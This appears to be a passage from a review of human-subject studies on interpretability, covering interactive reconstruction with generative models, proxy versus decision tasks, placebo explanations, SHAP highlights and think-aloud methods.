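In the ground-truth model, two dials set the line's slope (z₁) and height (z₂), and three set the wave's amplitude (z₃), frequency (z₄) and phase (z₅), or where in its cycle it starts. The distance between two curves is the share of points at which they differ by more than 0.5. The threshold is a distance of 0.1, so the curves may differ by more than 0.5 at no more than six of the 64 points.

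Suppose the slope, frequency and phase already match, but the starting curve has height 0 and amplitude 1, while the target has height 2 and amplitude 3. If the points cover whole waves evenly, the curves agree at about 23% of them. A participant who knows what the dials do sees that the target is higher and has taller waves, so they turn the height up to 2. Agreement falls to about 16%, because the curves are now close only briefly, as they cross. The participant then turns up the amplitude, and when it reaches 2.5, no point is out by more than 0.5 and the question ends. Someone who didn't know what the dials did and only watched the percentage would probably have undone the first move, although it was correct.

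With an entangled model, the dial that raises the curve might also tilt it and squeeze the waves together. The same participant would then have to correct each change with other dials, which have side effects of their own.

Ross and colleagues logged nearly every movement of the dials. From these records they calculated the share of questions completed, the time taken, the total distance the dials moved, and the error summed over the attempt, which is higher for people who wander far from the target before reaching it. Participants also rated the difficulty from 1 to 7.

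The design of interactive reconstruction follows from complaints about earlier studies. When an explanation appears in a separate part of the screen from the question, people can ignore it and guess. In interactive reconstruction, participants can answer only by using the model's controls. They also work with the whole model rather than a simplified account of it, and they see the effect of every action.

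### The task used for comparison

To find out whether these features mattered, the team made a second task without them. In the single-dimension task, participants see one output and say whether a particular hidden dial is set to low, medium or high. They can compare the output with examples on the screen. One version groups the examples by the dial's setting, and the other shows rows of outputs in which only that dial changes. Participants learn whether they were right only after answering.

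This task resembles the prediction tasks used for discriminative models, but it isn't representative of them because Ross and colleagues deliberately gave it the features they thought harmful. If it fails, that is evidence against this combination of features, not against every task that uses fixed pictures.

### Four studies

The team ran four studies, two small ones in which participants thought aloud and two larger ones on Mechanical Turk:

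- Three graduate students tried both tasks on artificial data, which helped the team correct unclear parts of the interface.
- Ninety crowdworkers then did one of the tasks on either Sinelines or dSprites, a set of small pictures of a shape that varies in form, size, rotation and position. Each person worked with all three models, in random order.
- Ten students did interactive reconstruction on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with three models each.
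- Another 105 crowdworkers did the same task on MNIST, with 15 people for each of seven models.

No ground-truth model exists for handwriting, so for MNIST the team compared methods that researchers believed to be more or less interpretable. One variant penalises statistical dependence between dials. InfoGAN is a different kind of generative model, designed to learn separate, meaningful dials. The semi-supervised model uses the same penalty as the first variant but is also trained on each digit's label. It therefore has a separate control for the digit, so the other dials can set the handwriting style.

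The table gives the crowdworkers' average results on interactive reconstruction. The last column is a standard disentanglement score, where 1 is perfect. It is blank for MNIST because nobody knows its true factors.

| Data | Model | Targets completed | Difficulty (1–7) | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 15% | 6.9 | 0.14 |
| | Variational autoencoder | 51% | 6.2 | 0.40 |
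| | Ground truth | 75% | 4.2 | 1.00 |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 34% | 5.9 | 0.21 |
| | Variational autoencoder | 63% | 4.1 | 0.40 |
| | Ground truth | 83% | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| MNIST, 5 dials | Autoencoder | 38% | 5.6 | |
| | Variational autoencoder | 40% | 5.9 | |
| | InfoGAN | 51% | 5.7 | |
| | Independence penalty | 61% | 5.0 | |
| | Semi-supervised | 72% | 3.4 | |
| MNIST, 10 dials | Autoencoder | 35% | 5.3 | |
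| | Semi-supervised | 71% | 4.4 | |

On the artificial data, people completed more targets with the more disentangled models, so the formulas measure something that matters to people. But people found one of the two variational autoencoders much harder than the other, although both have the same disentanglement score. A student using the dSprites model said two of its dials moved the shape diagonally. The Sinelines model had cleanly separated the line's slope and height, and only the wave's properties remained mixed up. A single score can hide which factors are mixed up, and some mixtures are evidently harder for people to use than others.

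The single-dimension task did not reliably separate the models. On Sinelines, with grouped examples, people gave the right setting for 81% of the autoencoder's dials but only 65% of the ground-truth model's. Guessing would give about 33%. A measure of interpretability should score the ground-truth model higher. When asked to rate whether "the dial makes sense", people on average agreed equally strongly for both models.

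The reversal had little to do with understanding. The autoencoder's high and low examples varied so little that participants could match them by eye, while the ground-truth model's dials were easy to understand but hard to read from a still picture. For instance, a phase near zero gives almost the same curve as a phase near a full cycle, although one counts as low and the other as high. One participant described their approach as "blind trust" in visual matching.

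### What participants said about the dials

The students who thought aloud let the team check whether high scores went with understanding. One of them worked out the ground-truth dials for dSprites during the first question, naming shape, size, rotation and the two directions of movement. The same student could not tell what the autoencoder's dials did.

In the handwriting study, participants could type a name next to each dial. Five people used the five-dial semi-supervised model, and four of them gave the digit control a name such as "number" or "class". All five named one of the other dials, and their labels included "rotate", "Rotation" and "LR Skew", which have similar meanings. Because they worked independently, their agreement is good evidence that they had identified real effects of the dials. For the autoencoder, no dial received more than one label, and one received none.

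All ten participants found the semi-supervised model easier to understand than the autoencoder. But none claimed to understand it completely, and their labels for one of its dials included "up", "Widthish" and "paint white". Much of the model's advantage seems to come from the digit control, which every participant mentioned. The result supports giving people a control they already have a word for. It is weaker evidence about whether the independence penalty alone makes dials clearer.

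When people understood what the dials did, they could pick the right one and turn it in the right direction, often solving a question in a single pass. With the autoencoder, many gave up trying to work out what the dials meant and turned each one until the percentage stopped rising. One participant said this took so little thought that they could hold a conversation at the same time.

### Does a good score mean that people understand?

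Ross and colleagues claim that the task measures understanding. The matching labels strongly support this, as does the fact that performance improved most consistently from the early questions to the late ones with the more interpretable models. But some participants completed targets by following the percentage (hill-climbing), which doesn't require knowing what any dial does. A completed target is therefore weak evidence that a person understood the model. A difference between two models' averages is better evidence, if blind search works about equally well on both.

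Experiments with a similar task show how well people do by blind search. *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (Vafa, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) measured steerability, which is how well people can get a model to produce something it is capable of producing. The study asked 277 people to reproduce images made by ten text-to-image models. Each person could write five prompts for the model that had made the image. Raters found the attempts unsatisfactory 60% of the time. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

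The researchers then gave each person's first prompt to a language model and had it write variations without seeing the target or any of the results. With as many attempts as people had, the best of these variations achieved 52% of people's improvement. With 20 attempts, the best achieved 87%. Much of what looks like learning may therefore come from trying several prompts and keeping the best.

In another experiment, 500 people worked with an older image model. Some rewrote their prompts as before, while others chose between pictures that the system suggested. When a trained program decided how much the suggestions should vary, the people choosing pictures improved on average more than twice as much as those who rewrote prompts. They only had to recognise which picture looked more like the target, which didn't require knowing more about the model, so success at reproducing a target is not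 in general a measure of understanding. It is a better measure in Ross and colleagues' task, where the dials stay the same from question to question and knowing them saves effort. Running a program that turned the dials blindly would show how many of each model's targets people could reach without that knowledge.

Some models might also be easier to search because they can produce a smaller range of outputs. Vafa and colleagues point out that a model with only one possible output would be perfectly steerable, and found that an image model became easier to steer when they restricted the range of pictures it could make. Ross and colleagues considered the same objection and judged a model's range by how accurately it could rebuild examples it had not seen in training, since a model that rebuilds them badly probably can't produce much variety. On MNIST, the semi-supervised model rebuilt digits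 more accurately than the model with only the independence penalty, and people still did better with the semi-supervised model. On Sinelines, the ground-truth model could produce every curve exactly and also had the best completion rate.

Those two cases are hard to explain by range alone. On dSprites, however, range may have contributed to the difference in completion rates. The autoencoder rebuilt the pictures most accurately and had the worst completion rate, while the ground-truth model rebuilt them least accurately and had the best, which is the order the objection predicts. A study that compares models this way should report both reconstruction accuracy and completion rate.

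### How firm the numbers are

In the crowdsourced handwriting study, Ross and colleagues kept only people who completed at least one of the seven targets, to exclude those who had given up or never noticed the digit control. This filter retained 88% of people who used the ten-dial semi-supervised model but only 42% of those who used the ten-dial autoencoder. The 15 people in the autoencoder group are therefore the more successful part of roughly 36 who tried.

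This filter makes the autoencoder look better than it was. If everyone excluded is counted as having completed nothing, its completion rate falls from 35% to about 15%, while the semi-supervised model's falls from 71% to about 62%. The gap grows from 36 points to about 47. The main conclusion still holds, but the published figure for the autoencoder covers only people who completed at least one target with it. The filter also explains why doubling the number of dials seemed to make little difference to the autoencoder's average. Its median dropped from three targets in seven to one, the lowest score a participant could have and still be included.

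The team ran 435 statistical tests, enough for about 22 to come out significant by chance. They therefore divided the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gave 0.00011. The difference in completion between the autoencoder and the ground-truth model is significant at this stricter threshold on both artificial data sets. On MNIST, the autoencoder and the semi-supervised model differ significantly in accumulated error but not in completion (p = 0.0006). The correction is strict because many of the tests measured overlapping things, but the study still reliably separates the best models from the worst. It provides much less evidence about the models in between.

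The models at the extremes were also the easiest to tell apart. Ross and colleagues assumed that the ground-truth models were more interpretable and tested whether the task's results matched that assumption. They did not check the results against a later decision, because they regard that as validating one proxy with another. The assumption is reasonable for a model whose dials set size and position. But a task that can distinguish such a model from an autoencoder may not be sensitive enough to rank two fairly good models, which is what a developer would usually want it to do.

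Participants also disputed the measure of distance. For handwriting, the score was the number of white pixels that the two digits shared, divided by the number that were white in either. People had to reach 75%, so two digits with 100 white pixels each had to share at least 86. A thin stroke that is the right shape but slightly out of place can score close to zero, and eight of the ten students who thought aloud said that the percentage did not match how similar the digits looked. Some people may therefore have failed even though they thought they had made a good copy.

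### More dials and more realistic pictures

Representations with five or ten numbers are tiny compared with the 512 used by StyleGAN2, a model that generates realistic images. Ross and colleagues expected that people might be overwhelmed by having to adjust many tens or hundreds of numbers, but later work suggests that this happens with far fewer.

*GANSlider* (Dang, Mecke and Buschek, 2022) gave the reconstruction task to 138 people on Prolific, using StyleGAN2 and pictures of faces. Participants had between one and ten sliders, which controlled the directions in which the model's faces varied most. The researchers left out the live percentage because some of Ross and colleagues' participants had relied on it and ignored the sliders. Participants decided when they were done.

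Each additional slider increased the number of actions by about 19% and made the final faces less accurate. Dang and colleagues concluded that people can struggle with as few as five to ten sliders, and they recommended showing no more than three to five at once. Everyone started with one slider and worked up to ten, so the true effect of extra sliders could be larger, because people had the most practice when they reached the hardest tasks.

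The study also compared plain sliders with "filmstrips", which show small previews of the face along each slider. People with plain sliders mostly started at the top and tried one after another. People with previews went straight to the slider they wanted, took fewer actions and overshot less often. But the researchers found no evidence that people with previews finished faster or made more accurate faces. Measuring accuracy alone would not have shown that they chose sliders more deliberately.

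Even people who chose sensibly could not always say what a slider did, and many asked for labels. Dang and colleagues describe this as learning to use a system without being able to explain it. Being able to use the system may be enough for someone editing portraits, but not for a scientist who wants to know which factors a model has found in medical data.

A more recent comparison shows that the choice of distance is still a problem. In *LatentGandr*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) had 15 students recreate six pictures of wild animals with two interfaces. One was the filmstrip design, and the other had people choose a neighbourhood of similar pictures before adjusting the details within it. The two were about equally accurate, but the new interface took more time and more actions. Accuracy was measured as the distance between the model's internal numbers, and in several cases the picture with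 the worse score looked more like the target. The score also combines two skills that participants distinguished in their comments. They found the new interface better for finding a starting point and sliders better for fine adjustments.

### Exploring a classifier through generated pictures

A generative model can also help people investigate a different model. Vanbrabant, Thys and colleagues (2026), in *From Embeddings to Exploration*, tested this with 16 computer scientists who were trying to understand classifiers of handwritten digits and of clothing. The usual tool is a static map on which each dot is a real image and similar images lie close together, but it can't show what lies between the dots. Their interactive version uses a variational autoencoder to generate a picture for any point on the map, and shows the classifier's label for that picture. People could pick two points and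 use a slider to watch one picture turn into the other.

Each participant used both the static and the interactive map while thinking aloud, in sessions that averaged 98 minutes. In one task, they had to say what would have to change for the classifier to switch from one class to another. They scored 63% on average with the static map and 90% with the interactive one. The difference was statistically significant, but the study was too small to estimate it precisely, and the plausible range runs from about 4 to 52 points. The task also closely matched the tool, since the slider shows the same kind of change that participants had to describe.

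Vanbrabant and colleagues found no significant difference in scores on the tasks of locating the boundary between two classes and identifying the most similar classes. On the boundary task, people who had used the interactive version first were more confident when they moved to the static map. The researchers attribute this to the map's neater clusters and warn that such clusters can make people overconfident.

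The last task asked people to rank three regions of the map by how much they trusted the classifier there. One region held real images of a single class, one held real images of several overlapping classes, and one held no real images. With the interactive version, nine of the 16 participants moved the empty region up their ranking. The generated pictures there looked clear and the classifier labelled them confidently, although there were no real examples to support the labels. Vanbrabant and colleagues recommend marking generated pictures plainly and showing how far each one is from the nearest real image.

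## Do results on artificial tasks predict results on decisions?

Results on artificial tasks do not dependably predict results on decisions, though the best-known evidence is narrower than its reputation suggests. In that experiment, people guessed an AI's answers equally well with two kinds of explanation, but one kind helped people catch more of the AI's mistakes when making their own decisions. Only the explanation people said they trusted and preferred reversed between the two tasks. Later experiments show that people can like an explanation that does not help them or even makes their choices worse.

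### Twenty-four plates of food

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) ran their meal-judging experiment alongside a proxy version with the same 24 photographs. In the proxy task, 183 crowdworkers guessed whether the AI would say that a plate reached a given percentage of fat. In the decision task, 102 others judged the fat content themselves, most with the AI's help.

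The AI was a simulation. The researchers wrote its answers and made it wrong on six of the 24 plates, always because it had misidentified the food. They explained its answers in two ways:

- *Example-based* explanations, which the researchers called inductive, showed photographs of four other plates that the AI considered similar. People had to work out for themselves what the plates had in common and what that implied about fat.
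- *Ingredient-based* explanations, which they called deductive, listed the main foods the AI had recognised. People then applied what they knew about each food, for instance that bacon is fatty.

Either kind could expose a mistake. The AI mistook one plate of churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and a participant could notice this by comparing the plate with the four example photographs. For another plate, it listed avocados and bacon when the photograph showed apples and beets.

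Each half of a session used one kind of explanation and included three of the AI's mistakes. The researchers presented the halves as two different AIs and asked people at the end to choose between them. In the proxy task, they also showed the true fat content, to test people's idea of the AI rather than their knowledge of nutrition. In the decision task, they hid the true fat content. 65 people saw the AI's answer with explanations, 19 saw the answer alone and 18 had no AI.

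| | Proxy task: examples | Proxy task: ingredients | Decision task: examples | Decision task: ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred this AI | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Trusted this AI more | 58% | 42% | 35% | 65% |
| Trust rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Correct on all plates | 64% | 64% | about 74% | about 73% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

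(The two approximate figures combine the published scores for plates the AI got right and plates it got wrong.)

People without the AI were right 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing on a yes-or-no question. Those who saw only the AI's answer scored 68%, and those who also saw explanations scored 74%. The AI alone scored 75%, so even with explanations, people using it did no better than the AI by itself.

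### What reversed and what did not

The reversal was only in what people reported, since proxy accuracy was the same for both explanations. The drop in preference from 62% to 37% is far larger than chance would usually produce in groups of this size. Proxy accuracy also failed to show a 15-point difference between the explanations in how well people coped with the AI's mistakes.

Proxy accuracy would not have helped a developer choose between the two designs. People's preferences on the proxy task would have favored the examples, which turned out to be better for catching mistakes. The developer would have chosen the design that was worse for catching mistakes if they had run the more realistic task and picked the AI people liked. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against relying on preference than against proxy tasks.

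The tie in proxy accuracy is also weak evidence about which explanation is better, because participants predicted the AI's answers badly with both. The true answer was on the screen and the AI was right on 18 of the 24 plates, so a participant who ignored the explanations and always gave the true answer would have scored 75%. The average was 64%. On the AI's mistakes, participants did worse than chance, presumably because the true answer misled them. Hase and Bansal's balanced test items had avoided this problem.

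### Attention as the likely cause

Buçinca and colleagues attribute the mismatch to attention, since people can ignore the explanation in a decision task but not in a proxy task. People avoid the effort of careful thought when they can.

This would explain both results. In the proxy task, people rated the ingredient lists as more mentally demanding, and 61% said that the ingredient-based AI took more thinking. They had to do that thinking, so they preferred the easier explanation. In the decision task they could skip it, and the researchers suspect that many accepted the AI's answer without checking the list. A long list may also have made the ingredient-based AI look more competent.

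The experiment did not test this account directly. The researchers asked about mental demand only in the proxy task, and they did not track where people looked in either task. The results of a small in-person session, in which people talked through their decisions, also fit the account.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) gives more direct evidence that people skip the thinking. The researchers asked 199 people to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a meal with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI, again right 75% of the time, suggested replacements and estimated how well each would work. Some people saw the suggestions at once. Others had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing them. The researchers call such obstacles cognitive forcing.

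When the AI overlooked the ingredient that mattered, people who saw its suggestions immediately picked the right ingredient only 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people given a forcing step and 49% for people with no AI. But every design with a forcing step also included an explanation, so the improvement may have come from examining the meal more carefully rather than from reading the explanation. Across all meals, accuracy was about the same with and without the forcing step (57% against 56%), which implies that the step also led people to reject a few more good suggestions.

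People who trusted and liked their AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos also report that the designs that reduced over-reliance the most got the worst ratings. But perceived complexity was the only rating that differed significantly between cognitive forcing designs and simple explanations.

People don't ignore every explanation. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that they weigh the effort of engaging with a task against what they stand to gain. In many earlier studies, reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task alone, so people had no reason to read it. If a task is hard and the explanation makes the AI's answer easier to check, people should accept fewer wrong answers. The results on the meal task fit this reasoning. A participant can compare four photographs with a plate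 at a glance, but has to check an ingredient list against the photograph item by item and then remember how fatty each food is.

### How much weight the experiment can bear

The 63% and 48% figures come from 65 people, who each judged three plates with each type of explanation. On average, people got 1.9 of the three right with examples and 1.4 with ingredients. The difference is statistically significant, but with so few plates per person it is only a rough estimate of the true gap.

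The increase from 68% to 74% with any explanation is less certain. Only 19 people saw the AI's answer without an explanation, and the statistical test treated all 2,016 answers as independent although they came from 84 people. Answers from the same person tend to be alike, so the test overstates the certainty of the increase.

The two tasks differed in more than attention. Each had different participants, who earned $2 for about seven minutes of guessing or $5 for about ten minutes of deciding. Whether participants could see the fat content may matter more. People who already know how fatty a meal is have little use for a list of its ingredients, while people who have to estimate it may find the list very useful. In the decision task, 68% said the ingredient-based AI was more helpful. Usefulness could therefore explain the reversal in preference even if attention did not differ. An experiment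 could separate the two explanations by showing the fat content to only half the participants in each task.

Buçinca and her co-authors repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and found the same significant effects, though they published no figures for the repeats. This makes a chance result unlikely, but it doesn't rule out effects of the set-up itself, such as the use of a simulated AI whose mistakes were all visible in its explanations. A real model can make mistakes that a list of ingredients wouldn't reveal.

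Evidence from other subjects supports the advantage of examples. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), Chen, Liao and colleagues had people predict incomes and classify short biographies. The model was right on 62.5% of the cases in the study.

| Accuracy of people's decisions | Incomes | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 61.1% | 60.0% |
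| AI with important features highlighted | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| AI with similar examples | 71.1% | 71.2% |

People did better with examples than they or the model did alone, which nobody achieved with the meals. These results make it more believable that examples help people decide. They don't show whether a proxy task would have predicted this benefit, so the evidence on the reversal still comes from one kind of task about food.

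### One proxy against another

Ross and colleagues, who devised the task with the dials, object to the whole comparison. Researchers seldom have access to the decisions that motivate their work, so they invent a decision task, which is also a proxy. On this view, the meal experiments tested only "whether one proxy predicts another". Elena Glassman is an author of both papers, so the objection is not hostile.

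This argument has some merit. Buçinca and her co-authors call their second task the "actual" one and class it as an application-grounded evaluation, reasoning that a nutrition tool is meant for ordinary people. But the crowdworkers were not choosing their own lunch, and their wrong answers did not affect what anyone ate. Participants could also score well without understanding the AI, since copying its answer for every plate would have matched the best group's score.

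The best reply is that an artificial decision task can still be informative. This one resembles ordinary use in the way that matters here, because people can ignore the explanation. If two proxies for the same decision favour different explanations, at least one must be misleading, so a researcher who has used only one needs a reason to think it was the right one. This reply succeeds against anyone who uses a guessing task to claim that an explanation will improve decisions, but it does not refute Ross and colleagues' narrower claim that their task measures understanding.

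The two groups agree about attention but draw different lessons from it. Ross and colleagues cite the meal experiments as a reason to build a task in which nobody can ignore the model. To test whether people can understand a model when they try, a task has to make them try, but such a task can't show whether they will try at work.

Baer and colleagues make a more modest case for guessing tasks. They accept that success may not carry over to decisions, but call the ability to predict an AI "a minimal requirement". If an explanation doesn't help people predict a simple AI in a controlled setting, where they have no other information, it is unlikely to help them decide in practice. Failing a guessing task would then be more informative than passing one, and researchers could use these tasks to discard bad explanations early and with little effort.

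This makes sense for explanations that are supposed to work by helping people understand the model. It doesn't apply to every kind of help, because people can also make better decisions with information that explains nothing about the model.

### Highlights that seemed helpful

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023) found a case of this in *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching*. They were interested in how people assign expert reviewers to scientific papers when a model scores how closely each candidate's publications match the paper. As a stand-in for that task, they gave 271 people on Prolific a short news summary and three articles, with a model's score for each article, and asked which article the summary described. People had three minutes per question. The team pre-registered the experiment.

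Four of the 16 questions were easy. In the 12 hard ones, all three articles covered similar events and differed in small details. The model gave the right article its highest score in only a third of the hard questions, which is no better than picking at random.

One group saw only the scores. The others also saw text highlighted by one of four methods. SHAP, a popular way of explaining models, marks the words that raised or lowered the model's score. BERTSum picks out three sentences that summarise the article. The researchers designed the other two methods for this task. Both find the sentences in each article that best match each sentence of the summary, one by comparing wording and the other, called Semantic, by comparing meaning.

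| Group | Correct on hard questions | Seconds per hard question |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 46.6% | 41.7 |
| SHAP | 35.2% | less than with scores only |
| BERTSum | 36.7% | 48.9 |
| Semantic | 58.6% | 32.9 |

The method that compared wording also produced a significant improvement. Neither it nor Semantic explains how the model arrives at its scores, so a test of how well people could predict the model might have shown no benefit from either.

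One summary, about the eruption of a Chilean volcano, shows how SHAP could do harm. The detail that identified the right article was that river levels had risen. Both task-specific methods brought out that detail, but the SHAP highlights did not. SHAP shows what mattered to the model, and the model was usually wrong on the hard questions, so even a perfectly accurate explanation would have drawn people towards words that led to a wrong answer.

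Most people in every group that saw highlights said the highlights were helpful, even in the two groups that did worse than people who saw none. Chen and Talwalkar, who had both worked on the experiment, later wrote in *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) that the explanations had made people more confident. But the experiment recorded whether people found the highlights helpful, not how confident they were, and someone can find a highlight helpful without feeling surer of the answer.

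People's comments still had some value, because specific questions revealed a problem that did not show up in answers to "Were the highlights helpful?" When asked which information had helped most, the SHAP group had no clear favourite, while the majority in the other three groups named the highlights. The SHAP group also complained most about having too many highlights.

Chen and Talwalkar acknowledge that both the task and the participants were stand-ins, so the objection about proxies applies here too. The experiment can't establish that SHAP would harm the assignment of reviewers, but it does show that people can call highlights helpful while choosing worse with them than other people do without them.

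### Explanations with nothing in them

Placebo explanations are a harder test of people's opinions because they are designed to give no useful information. Joe Shymanski, Jacob Brue and Sandip Sen ran two experiments with them. In both, people practised a task with an AI's feedback and then did similar problems without its explanations. One group got useful explanations, another got placebos and a third got none.

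The first experiment in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) used chess puzzles. After a wrong move, the AI recommended a better one. For one puzzle, the placebo explanation was that the recommended move was "the most advantageous", which the player could already assume. The useful explanation was that the move used a pawn to attack the king and rook at once. On the test puzzles, people who had practised with useful explanations scored significantly better than those who had practised with placebos. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between any of the groups, including the one with no explanations.

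The chess result is fairly weak. The researchers dropped 163 of the 371 test attempts because players had not finished, had taken too long or had made too many mistakes. Players also did not do significantly better with the useful explanations than with no explanation.

The second experiment, reported in *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), was larger and better controlled. Its 189 participants chose at what age fictional Americans should start claiming Social Security, the state pension, to receive the most money over their lifetimes. After each practice case, everyone saw the best age. A placebo explanation added that this age "produces the most benefits in the long run". A useful explanation gave a reason, such as that someone likely to live a long time should claim later to receive larger monthly payments.

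In the test, people who had seen useful explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 for people who had seen placebos and 2.87 for people who had seen no explanations. Useful explanations were significantly better than placebos. Compared with no explanations, they significantly raised the bonuses people earned for accuracy, but the difference in years fell just short of significance. Yet people were about equally satisfied with the AI whether they had seen useful explanations or placebos, and the researchers could rule out a difference of more than half a point on a seven-point scale.

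One reason may be that people answer such questions from a general impression. In Baer and colleagues' curve experiment, participants' five ratings of the heat maps correlated far more strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83) than any of them did with accuracy.

Some ratings in the pension experiment were more informative. People who felt that the practice had prepared them well made smaller errors in the test (a correlation of −0.39), and so did people who thought the explanations had helped them understand (−0.32). Enjoyment of the AI and satisfaction with it were almost uncorrelated with error. But participants saw their errors and bonuses after each test case and filled in the survey after the test, so those who felt well prepared may have known that they had done well. Asking them before the test would show whether they could tell that an explanation had taught them something.

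## What do think-aloud sessions add to crowdsourced experiments?

Think-aloud sessions show how people reach their answers, which a score alone can't do. They often reveal strategies and misunderstandings that researchers didn't think to measure. But few people take part, and talking may change how they treat an explanation, so the sessions are a poor guide to how common those strategies are or which explanation most people prefer.

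In several of the experiments described so far, researchers ended up guessing what participants had been thinking. In the apartment experiments, asking a dozen people to think aloud while they estimated prices might have shown whether the coefficients distracted them from the odd layouts. It could not have shown that clear models raised people's estimates, because that required hundreds of people randomly assigned to groups. Researchers who pair the two methods use the experiment to estimate an effect and the think-aloud sessions to find out what produced it.

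### Running a session

Think-aloud sessions held before an experiment can expose confusing instructions and suggest hypotheses, which the experiment then tests on new people. Sessions held afterwards can suggest reasons for a result, but those reasons still need to be tested. Ross and colleagues did both, alternating small sessions with large experiments.

The standard think-aloud instructions come from Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*. Participants focus on the task and say whatever passes through their minds, without describing or explaining it. Most people, especially students, expect to explain themselves, so the researcher first gives them simple practice tasks, such as multiplying 24 by 36 aloud. Good practice speech is fragmentary, like "carry the 2" or "let's see". Hertzum and Holmegaard (2013), in *Thinking Aloud in the Presence of Interruptions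 and Time Constraints*, also had people count the windows in a friend's home and take a pen apart. When a participant fell silent, the experimenter reminded them to "keep talking".

Researchers record the sound, and often the screen, so they can match the participant's words to their actions. They then transcribe the recording and code it by labeling each relevant remark with a category such as "doubts the AI". They may fix the categories beforehand or develop them while reading. Ideally, two people code some of the same transcripts independently and report how often they agree.

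Even a careful transcript has gaps, because people don't voice steps they have practised so often that they no longer notice them. Ericsson and Simon therefore recommend working out in advance the different routes a person could take to an answer, so that a few fragments are enough to tell which one someone took.

### Counting true and false statements

Coding can also produce a score. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) built a music recommender and tested how well 17 people without a computer science background understood it. The system first found artists popular with listeners of similar taste, then used 100 decision trees to choose among those artists' songs based on features such as loudness and tempo.

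Each participant heard up to eight recommended songs and received explanations on paper. The researchers varied the explanations' soundness (how accurately they described the system) and completeness (how much of the system they covered). The soundest version showed a sample of the real decision trees, while the least sound replaced them with a single rule about one feature. The most complete version added a chart of the whole process.

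After each song, a researcher asked why the participant thought the system had picked it. A statement counted as correct if it named a feature the system used, and as incorrect if it named one the system didn't use or misdescribed the process. Two researchers separately coded two full transcripts and agreed on 83% of the codes they had applied. One of them then coded the rest. The score was the number of correct statements minus the number of incorrect ones, across the session and a final questionnaire, and ran from 0 to 10.

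Three of the four highest scores came from people given explanations that were both sound and complete, although Kulesza and colleagues had expected the detail to overwhelm them. People given sound but incomplete explanations had some of the lowest scores. But each group had only four or five people, so one or two unusually quick participants could have produced much of this pattern.

The participants' statements are more informative than the ranking. At some point, every participant assumed the system had information it didn't, such as the tone of the singer's voice, although a sheet in front of them listed everything it used. One had read that sheet several times and still asked whether the computer had access to the lyrics. Participants also talked much more about features than about how the system combined them, and some gave a single feature as the only reason the system chose a song.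 A prediction test would have recorded these participants' wrong answers without identifying the false beliefs behind them.

Subtracting incorrect statements from correct ones loses some of this detail. Someone who makes ten correct statements and six incorrect ones gets the same score as someone who makes four correct statements and no incorrect ones, although the first person knows more and is more confused. Kulesza and colleagues limited the advantage of talkative people by counting each type of statement at most once per song.

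Asking "why" after every song also goes beyond thinking aloud in Ericsson and Simon's sense, because participants have to give reasons. This is a reasonable way to find out what people can learn from a set of explanations, but it doesn't show whether they would read any of them while listening to music at home.

### Data scientists and their charts

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, moved from qualitative to quantitative evidence in three stages. They interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems in their daily work, planted those problems in a data set, and watched 11 others look for them. They then tested the main findings in an online survey of 197 data scientists. The survey served the same purpose as a crowdsourced experiment, with random assignment and many more people, although the participants were not crowdworkers.

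The data set held census records from 1994, and the model predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. For 10% of the people above that income, the researchers had replaced the true age with 38, the average. This imitated a common way of filling in missing values and made the predictions jump at age 38. Six participants used charts of a generalised additive model (GAM), which gives every feature its own curve and adds up the results. The other five used SHAP, whose highlights had misled people in the document-matching experiment.

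Kaur and colleagues counted a problem as found if the participant expressed any confusion or suspicion about it. Even so, participants found an average of only 2.5 of the six problems. Four of the 11 questioned the jump at 38, and one noticed that the data listed the same kind of employer under three names. Yet their average confidence that they understood the charts was 5.6 out of 7.

The participants' remarks show how they could miss problems and still be confident. One saw the jump at 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Another reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Both had seen evidence of a fault and found reasons to dismiss it. A count of missed problems would not have distinguished them from people who never looked. Two others, by contrast, gave up on their tool because it didn't explain enough.

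With 11 people, the researchers could not tell whether any chart would have been equally persuasive. To test this, the survey showed about half the respondents charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These respondents were less confident that the model was reasonable, so the mere presence of a chart was not what persuaded people. But they were no more likely to voice suspicions, and their ratings of the model's readiness for use did not differ significantly from those of other respondents. Across all groups, about two-thirds rated its readiness above the midpoint.

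The survey also measured how common the misunderstanding was among data scientists, which the sessions could not do with only 11 people, though they had suggested that people were confused by the scores on the charts. Only 5.6% of respondents accurately described what the score represented on charts of single predictions, and only 1.9% did so for each of the other two kinds of chart. About half did not understand it at all.

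### Eleven people and the plates of food

What participants said aloud helped to explain the scores in both of those studies, but it contradicted them in the meal experiments. Buçinca and colleagues invited 11 people to a laboratory to think aloud while doing the decision task with both kinds of explanation. All were aged 23 to 29, and most were graduate students in fields such as design, biomedical engineering and education. The researchers recorded their voices and screens, then interviewed them about the two AIs.

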